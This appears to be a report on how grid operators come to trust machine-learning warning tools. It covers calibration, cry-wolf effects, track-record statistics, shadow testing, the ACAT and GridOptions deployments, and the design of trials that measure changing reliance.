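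A student who knows only the average should always pay when the price is 25 tokens and never when it is 75. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action. The opposite choice, the "siren" action, makes sense only when the forecast for that round justifies it. Some students saw the probability for the round, some saw only advice ("take the risk" or "take the cost"), and some saw both. Each combination of price and forecast type had 30 students.

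| How often students made the right choice | Probability only | Advice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast supports the status quo action | 78–81% | 86–87% | 83% |
| Forecast calls for the siren action | 88–94% | 62–68% | 82–91% |

(The ranges cover the two prices.)

On a grid, the status quo is usually to take no action, and a warning is meant to prompt the operator to act. The game therefore suggests that a probability helps most when the operator needs to act on a warning. But the thresholds at which students should have changed their action were 25% and 75%, so the result may not hold for a grid warning at 2%.

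Past errors made students less willing to follow a siren forecast in every format. In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds of following the next siren forecast by about 5% if students saw probabilities, and by about 9% if they saw only advice. After 20 such errors, the odds would be about a third of their original value with probabilities and about a seventh with advice alone. Practice made students more likely to follow siren forecasts, so actual compliance fell less than this. In a follow-up with 118 students, explaining how the advice was calculated slightly reduced the cry-wolf effect but didn't significantly improve their choices.

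Bolton and Katok think that the loss of credibility depends on the gap between the uncertainty a forecast states and the uncertainty people experience. Their game had no forecaster who exaggerated, but their reasoning suggests that one would lose credibility. If a tool displays 95% confidence for warnings that are right 60% of the time, 40 of every 100 will be false when the operator expects five. The operator may act faster at first and then discount everything the tool displays.

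Some evidence favours exaggerating a tool's confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) mentions work from 2022 in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI model appeared more confident than it should have been. This could easily happen when people under-use good advice, as students in alarm experiments often do. Exaggerating confidence would be risky in a control room, where the same operators may use a tool for years.

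### Can people correct for a miscalibrated tool?

People can learn to correct for a tool that is consistently overconfident or underconfident if they find out quickly whether it was right. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people watched moving coloured dots, then saw a simulated AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. The numbers of dots were equal, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

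| AI's confidence | Correct answers, first ten rounds | Correct answers, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

log-odds of the AI being right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the stated confidence

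Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the score. After each round, both shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. At the start, people treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen so far that they treated a stated 50% as about 13%. The AI's mistakes changed their baseline trust more than its correct answers did.

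People had much more trouble with reversed scores. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the group that saw them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% of each of the other groups.

An operator with the tool in the worked example would see 50 warnings in a little over two weeks. But Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it often is on a grid. The AI in their study also kept the same bias throughout, and an operator can't learn one correction for a tool that is overconfident in spring and underconfident in a storm.

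The confidence errors in such experiments are also fairly small. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a simulated assistant for user studies whose stated confidence of 80% corresponded to an actual probability of about 70% on average. The error was much larger in the earlier example of a grid tool trained on too many insecure cases, where a stated 90% corresponded to an actual probability of about 1%.

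A tool's confidence can also influence how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's. This helped underconfident people who worked with a more confident AI, but made matters worse for overconfident people when the AI was even more confident. People whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely also tended to make worse joint decisions with the AI. An operator whose confidence follows the tool's is less useful as a check on it.

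Explaining the uncertainty may not prevent this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence.

### Why the number may be wrong

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) points out that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, so their high-confidence predictions are often wrong. Calibration can fix much of this, as it did for Cremer and Strbac's model, but it only fits the probabilities to the cases engineers used to calibrate the model.

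A tool's calibration can fail when the grid changes. A shift in the base rate distorts the probabilities, just as training data with too many insecure cases does. If engineers calibrate a tool when 1% of cases are insecure and the share later falls to 0.1%, a displayed 70% means about a 19% chance that the case is insecure. If the share rises to 10% during a heatwave, the same 70% means a chance of about 96%.

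A tool's stated confidence is hardest to check in rare conditions. If a tool has given five warnings at its highest confidence level during ice storms and four were right, the true share of correct warnings could be from about 30% to nearly 100%. A yearly average doesn't help, because a tool that is well calibrated on 100,000 ordinary cases can be badly wrong in a dozen unusual ones without much effect on the average.

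An out-of-training notice is meant to flag cases unlike the tool's training data, but it needs a reliable measure of how unusual a case is. The measure that worked best for Cerar and colleagues on the Slovenian grid didn't help on a simulated grid. Frequent notices can also have a cry-wolf effect. If a notice appeared for every grid state without an earlier match, operators in Slovenia would see it on about two assessments in five and would probably stop reading it. Engineers would have to reserve it for changes that make the tool less accurate.

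### What a grid display should state

The most useful way to show confidence is probably to give the tool's record, such as "of the last 40 warnings at this level, 28 were confirmed". This frequency doesn't depend on the model's own scores, so operators don't have to work out how to correct those scores themselves, as Li and Steyvers's participants did. The count also shows how much evidence there is. With 28 out of 40, the long-run share of warnings that are confirmed is probably between 55% and 82%, whereas "70%" alone could come from ten cases or a thousand.

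"Confirmed" should mean that a full power flow found the same violation, not that the line tripped. The count should include every warning at that level, because the warnings operators choose to check are mostly the ones they already find believable. The display should also name the contingency, the equipment that would overload, and the size of the overload, because people tolerate unnecessary warnings better when they can see the reason. If a conventional simulation has already confirmed the current warning, the display should show this, and the record then matters much less.

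A record can go out of date like any other calibration. In the example of graded warnings, the upper level had 130 warnings a year, so collecting 40 would take nearly four months. An operator could therefore be looking at a record from a mild spring during the first heatwave of summer. Showing the dates the record covers would at least let the operator notice that it is out of date.

Researchers have tested some parts of this proposal, mostly on students. The experiments on likelihood alarms support showing levels, and the salting task and the cost-loss game support showing a probability next to a recommendation. For ranges, Bolton and Katok cite a 2012 study in which people interpreted forecasts more consistently when they saw a range of probabilities together with a verbal term such as "likely". This is evidence that people understood the forecasts better, but it doesn't show that they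 complied with them more.

Evidence is mixed on how much a tool's stated accuracy record affects trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes earlier research in which a model's stated and actual accuracy affected trust more than its confidence in each case did. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they got only 49.8% of answers right after seeing its prediction. They would probably have done much better by always accepting its answers. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting recommendation. Experienced operators, who have more reason to be confident, might discount a tool's record in the same way.

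Those participants saw a single figure for the AI's overall accuracy, which didn't show them which answers to trust. An accuracy record for each warning level would be more specific. Before the main task, Wiczorek and colleagues told their students how often each colour was correct, but because they told every student, the experiment can't show whether this made a difference. None of these experiments tested a record that changes as new warnings come in, or an out-of-training notice.

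## What track record would a learned tool need?

A learned tool would need years of live operation to show that it rarely misses a problem, because real problems are rare. With ten independent problems a year, the tool would have to catch every one for about six years before engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20. Tests on recorded and simulated cases can shorten the wait, but operators may form an opinion of the tool after its first few warnings.

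### How many events are enough?

The miss rate is the share of real problems for which the tool stays silent, or 1 minus the hit rate. A tool with a miss rate of 5% has a 60% chance of catching ten independent problems in a row, so a perfect first year proves little. The chance of catching n in a row is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If a tool catches 59 problems out of 59, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. They need a longer record if it misses any:

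| Misses so far | Problems needed | Years, at ten problems a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 6 |
| 1 | 93 | 9 |
| 2 | 124 | 12 |

Good tools can also fail this test. A tool that misses only 1% of problems has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59, so a utility that insists on a perfect record could easily reject a tool whose miss rate is one-fifth of the acceptable rate.

The problems also have to be independent. The 105 insecure assessments a year in the worked example come from only about nine episodes, so counting assessments would make the record look more than ten times as long as it is. Even separate episodes may share a cause, such as a week of extreme heat, and a tool that catches one will probably catch the rest.

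The PPV looks easier to establish. It takes about 96 independent warnings to measure a PPV near 50% to within ten percentage points, according to the usual formula for a 95% margin of error:

Margin = 1.96 × √(PPV × (1 − PPV) / number of warnings)

If an automatic check raised the PPV in the worked example to 50%, about 200 warnings a year would remain, and collecting the 96 needed to measure the PPV would take six months. But if the true warnings form nine episodes a year and the false ones about as many, there are only about 18 independent warnings a year, and measuring the PPV would take more than five years.

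Researchers can run as many benchmark cases as they like on a computer, but they can't create that many real grid emergencies. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, ran a control-room assistant 1,416 times without it breaking any of four safety rules. That gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 99.8% for how often the rules hold.

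NERC's 2024 advice on machine learning in control rooms covers testing, confidence intervals and operator involvement. Confidence intervals are especially useful early on, because even a record of ten problems caught out of ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

### Testing without waiting for trouble

Shadow operation means running a tool on live data and recording its output without letting operators act on it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that analysts then know what the tool would have recommended in every case, even though the decision-maker never saw it. Another advantage on a grid is that the tool's warnings don't affect the conditions they warn about. Engineers can save each case and rerun it later.

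Warnings are easy to grade this way because there are few of them, but misses are much harder to find. The tool in the worked example has five misses among about 104,000 silent cases a year, so a random sample of 1,000 silent cases would probably contain none. Checking every silent case is feasible for simple overloads, since RTCA already runs every five minutes. Simulating stability after a fault takes 57 seconds, so rerunning a year of assessments one after another would take about 69 days for a single contingency. Engineers would have to start with the cases where the tool's confidence was lowest and accept that they may overlook misses where it was high.

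Shadow operation also can't test a tool any faster than problems occur. Replaying saved data is quicker, and a utility with ten years of data and ten problems a year can test a tool on 100 problems within days. The tool must not have trained on those problems, and the data should be what the control room had at the time, including the wrong measurements. Data corrected since then would leave out the errors that have caused so much trouble for older tools.

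A replay also needs to cover many different moments. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tested a program that searches for better grid layouts on two European grids, using a single moment from a historic day for each. Running the same optimisation at other moments on the same grid gave vastly different results. A good result from replaying one famous blackout would therefore be weak evidence of how a tool would perform in the next one.

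Neither method shows whether operators will heed the tool. Simulator drills can, because trainers can stage a problem whenever they want and record what the operator does. But a drill with a problem every ten minutes resembles the laboratory experiments more than a control room, and a drill with a realistic base rate would leave the operator waiting for days between problems. Drills are probably best for testing whether operators understand a warning and can act on it in time, not whether they will still believe the tool's warnings after a year.

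### When does an old record expire?

A track record applies only to one version of a tool on one version of the grid. Wang and Baiocchi limit their method to algorithms that are not retrained during the trial. If engineers retrain a grid tool every three months, only two or three real problems will occur while each version is in use.

Engineers can recover part of the old version's record by running the new version on the saved cases. Suppose the old version caught all 59 problems in those cases. If the new version catches the same 59 and didn't train on any of them, it has passed the same test. But engineers will want to train on those cases, because examples of real problems are scarce. Retraining may well improve the tool, but it leaves less evidence of how well the tool works. If engineers hold back 20 of the 59 for testing and the tool catches all 20, the miss rate could still be as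 high as 14%.

A change to the grid, such as a new line or power station that alters the flows around it, can have a similar effect even if the tool itself is unchanged. Most changes of layout make little difference, so restarting the count for every one would be excessive. A sensible compromise would be to replay old cases on the changed network model and restart the count only for contingencies where the tool's errors have increased.

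### What happened when engineers used a learned tool

Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested a learned tool called ACAT in a replica of a control room. ACAT recommends actions to remove the violations that contingency analysis finds, and uses a neural network to check that those actions wouldn't cause new violations. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which one participant dealt with seven scenarios on a 118-bus test grid, with and without ACAT's recommendations. The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate and experience of real-time control room operation, according to *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022).

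The participant often disregarded ACAT. The tool recommended load shedding too often, although the participant solved every scenario without shedding load, and it never suggested common remedies such as switching a line or starting an idle power station. It also identified equipment by bus number instead of substation name. The participant was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, and said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

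After each trial, the participant rated either ACAT or the written operating procedures on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first trial, ACAT scored about as well as the procedures for reliability, competence and ease of understanding. ACAT's ratings dropped quickly in the second trial and soon settled. In five of the seven scenarios, they averaged between 1.7 and 2.3, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures.

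The participant's trust in ACAT stayed low even after later successes. In one scenario, the participant's actions with ACAT received a penalty score of 182 for cost and disruption, compared with 369 on the first attempt without it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the participant had seen the scenario before. The participant also reported having too little exposure to ACAT to judge its reliability, so an operator can apparently form a firm opinion of a tool on evidence they consider insufficient.

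In another scenario, the participant used ACAT to find a solution that removed every violation in the study program, but then left out one switching step on the simulated live grid, confident that it was unnecessary. Some violations remained. Scoring only the outcome would wrongly count this against ACAT. A fair record therefore needs separate entries for the tool's advice, the operator's actions, and the simulated result of following the advice.

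Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, report further experiments on the 118-bus grid with operations engineering staff and a recommender of the same type. Participants reduced the total violations in 85% of scenarios. The other results compare a penalty for the cost and risk of their actions:

| Person and tool together, compared with | Result | Share of scenarios |
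|---|---|---|
| The person alone | Equal or lower penalty | 57% |
| The tool alone | Lower penalty | 83% |

The people seem to have helped the tool more than it helped them. They did as well or better with the tool in 57% of scenarios, and better without it in the other 43%. These percentages may come from very few scenarios, since four out of seven is 57% and five out of six is 83%. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 57% runs from about 18% to 90%, which is compatible with a tool that usually helps or one that usually hinders.

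The pilot can't show how people react to false alarms, because every scenario contained a real problem. It tested whether the participant would take the tool's advice on how to fix a violation they already knew about. But bad advice seems to have had much the same effect as a false alarm. The participant stopped paying attention to a tool that was sometimes useful.

### First impressions and second-hand reports

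The fall in the PNNL participant's trust fits other research. Wang and Baiocchi cite two experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to rely on it too little later. Mistakes also weighed more than correct answers in the experiment with coloured dots.

A grid tool can easily start badly through bad luck. Even with a PPV of 50%, there is a one in eight chance that its first three warnings are all false. If 20 control rooms adopted such a tool, two or three of them would probably begin that way. At a PPV of 9%, the first ten warnings would all be false about 40% of the time.

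A tool that starts badly can also lose operators' trust permanently, because they learn whether a warning was true by checking it. If they stop checking after three false warnings, they won't find out that later warnings were true, and their opinion of the tool won't improve. Engineers could prevent this by having someone else check every warning and send operators the results, including those for warnings they ignored.

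Operators will have to learn most of what they know about a tool from such reports anyway. An operator who works a fifth of the shifts would see about 40 of 200 warnings a year and two of the ten real problems, and would need about 30 years to witness 59 problems. Colleagues fill some of the gap with stories at shift handover, but they are probably more likely to pass on a spectacular failure than a routine success.

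Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that people responded to more alarms after hearing that fewer of them would be false. This suggests that a utility could share the results of shadow operation with operators to make them more likely to respond to a new tool from the start. It could also tell them when an old tool has improved.

The reported track record has to match what operators then experience, and chance alone can make it look wrong. If a tool has a PPV of 50%, three or fewer of its first ten warnings will be true about 17% of the time. Operators who have heard only that "half the warnings are true" could conclude that they were misled. It would be better to tell them beforehand that roughly one control room in six will see a run like this.

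### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid company, uses a tool called GridOptions in a working control room. The tool proposes substation reconfigurations to relieve overloaded lines, rather than warning of problems. Reconfiguring substations changes the routes that power takes and costs much less than redispatch. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a control room.

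It is not mainly a learned tool, though. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) describes it as a combination of dynamic programming, a standard method for optimising sequences of decisions, and rules based on knowledge of the grid. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how the first version worked. It covered nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks had brought unfamiliar flows, and planned for the following day:

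1. A quick approximate calculation finds the flows for every permitted layout at each time of day, both with all equipment in service and after each single loss.
2. A filter keeps layouts that stay within limits for many hours.
3. An optimiser combines these into strategies for the whole day. It weighs the loading of the lines against the number and complexity of switching actions.
4. Another filter picks 20 to 30 strategies that differ from one another.
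5. The commercial program that TenneT already uses in daily operation runs a full contingency analysis of each one.

The last step is an automatic check, and the same kind of check could also remove false warnings. Operators see the results in a table and choose a strategy or none.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, and that the proposals were significantly better than those operators often consider. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved several hours of congestion. These benefits were calculated, so they don't show how often operators adopted a proposal or whether it worked as well in reality. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors, and suggest evaluating the strategies afterwards against real-time data.

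The first deployment gave operators a fixed shortlist of strategies, which TenneT planned to update about once a month after testing on historical days and discussion with operators. Calculating a new set every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar strategy before they could use it. A fixed shortlist probably also helps a track record to develop, because an operator can learn much more about when a strategy works by seeing it on 20 days than by seeing it once.

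For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. GridOptions was at an early stage, and operators compared its proposals with their own judgement. They were also used to checking forecasts by hand, because new ones came only every one to three hours and often didn't match the live grid.

During one shift, the load on a line rose to 110% and then 120% of its limit, although the forecast showed no congestion. The operator tested two switching options, found that neither was enough, and isolated part of the grid as a temporary fix before arranging redispatch. The cause was a facility that had declared zero output but was producing 70 megawatts. GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting program, so its input would have shown no overload to plan for. Its developers might reasonably blame the forecast,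 but an operator would still see a problem that the tool had missed. A track record should count such cases as misses and note the cause separately.

TenneT is introducing GridOptions gradually. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that operators currently keep full control, and that closer cooperation can follow only once the tool has sufficiently shown that it is reliable, robust and explainable. They add that someone still needs to quantify its reliability. Even this tool, which has had more contact with operators than most, doesn't yet have the kind of track record the arithmetic requires.

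Similar tools elsewhere seem no further along. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found trials of tools for optimising grid layouts promising, but concluded that current tools "remain confined to test environments or limited control room support". The tools had underdeveloped interfaces and no connection to the control room's main systems.

Letting operators reject a tool's worst suggestions before it goes live is one way to avoid a bad start. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed layouts to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the reasons for refusal into rules for the optimiser. A few such sessions would probably have revealed ACAT's tendency to suggest load shedding before the participant lost trust in the tool.

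### How to measure a response that changes

A trial that compares operators with and without a tool for a few weeks could give a misleading answer, because the cry-wolf effect and complacency both take time to develop. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that operators deal with the following shares of real problems in time (invented figures):

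| Operator's history with the tool | Problems dealt with in time |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Gets it today for the first time | 90% |
| Has had it all year | 84% |
| Had it all year and loses it today | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change that comes from having used the tool before, here a loss of 6 points. Together they make up the global effect, a gain of 4 points. The skilling effect is the difference between operators who have just lost the tool and those who never had it, here a loss of 6 points. That loss would matter a great deal when the tool fails.

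If researchers measured only the overall effect in a trial, they would see a modest success and miss the decline since the first day. That decline could come from a cry-wolf effect or from complacency, so they also need to record late responses to warnings separately from problems that operators overlook when the tool gives no warning.

To separate the four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which chance decides when each person gains or loses the tool. With six crews and four quarters, it could look like this:

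| Crew | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| B | None | None | None | None |
| C | None | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| D | None | None | Tool | Tool |
| E | Tool | None | None | None |
| F | Tool | Tool | None | None |

At the start of the third quarter, comparing crew D with crew B gives the immediate effect, A with D the habituation effect, A with B the global effect, and F with B the skilling effect. In practice, each row would need several crews, because one crew may simply be better than another.

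A common alternative is to show or hide the tool's advice at random for each decision. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results if people's behaviour carries over from one decision to the next, as when they tire of alerts or come to trust the tool too much. For example, dealing with five false warnings can change how an operator responds to the sixth case. Assigning each person to have the tool or not for the whole trial works well for measuring the global effect, and may need fewer people, but it can't separate the other three.

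Any of these designs would be difficult to use on a grid because real problems are rare. With ten a year and six crews, each crew would face fewer than two on average. The trial would have to measure something more frequent, such as how long operators take to open a warning and whether they check it, and study emergency responses mostly in drills.

The method also assumes that one person's experience with the tool doesn't affect another's decisions. That is unrealistic in a control room like TenneT's, where operators sit together facing the same large display and hand over to the next shift. Assigning whole control rooms would be safer, but then many utilities would have to cooperate, and their grids and training differ.

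Finally, the hidden tool may detect a real danger that the crews working without it have missed, and nobody would want to keep quiet for the sake of the experiment. An engineer could watch the hidden warnings and pass on any that a full simulation confirms as urgent. The experiment would then understate the tool's benefit, because the crews without it would get some of its most valuable warnings.
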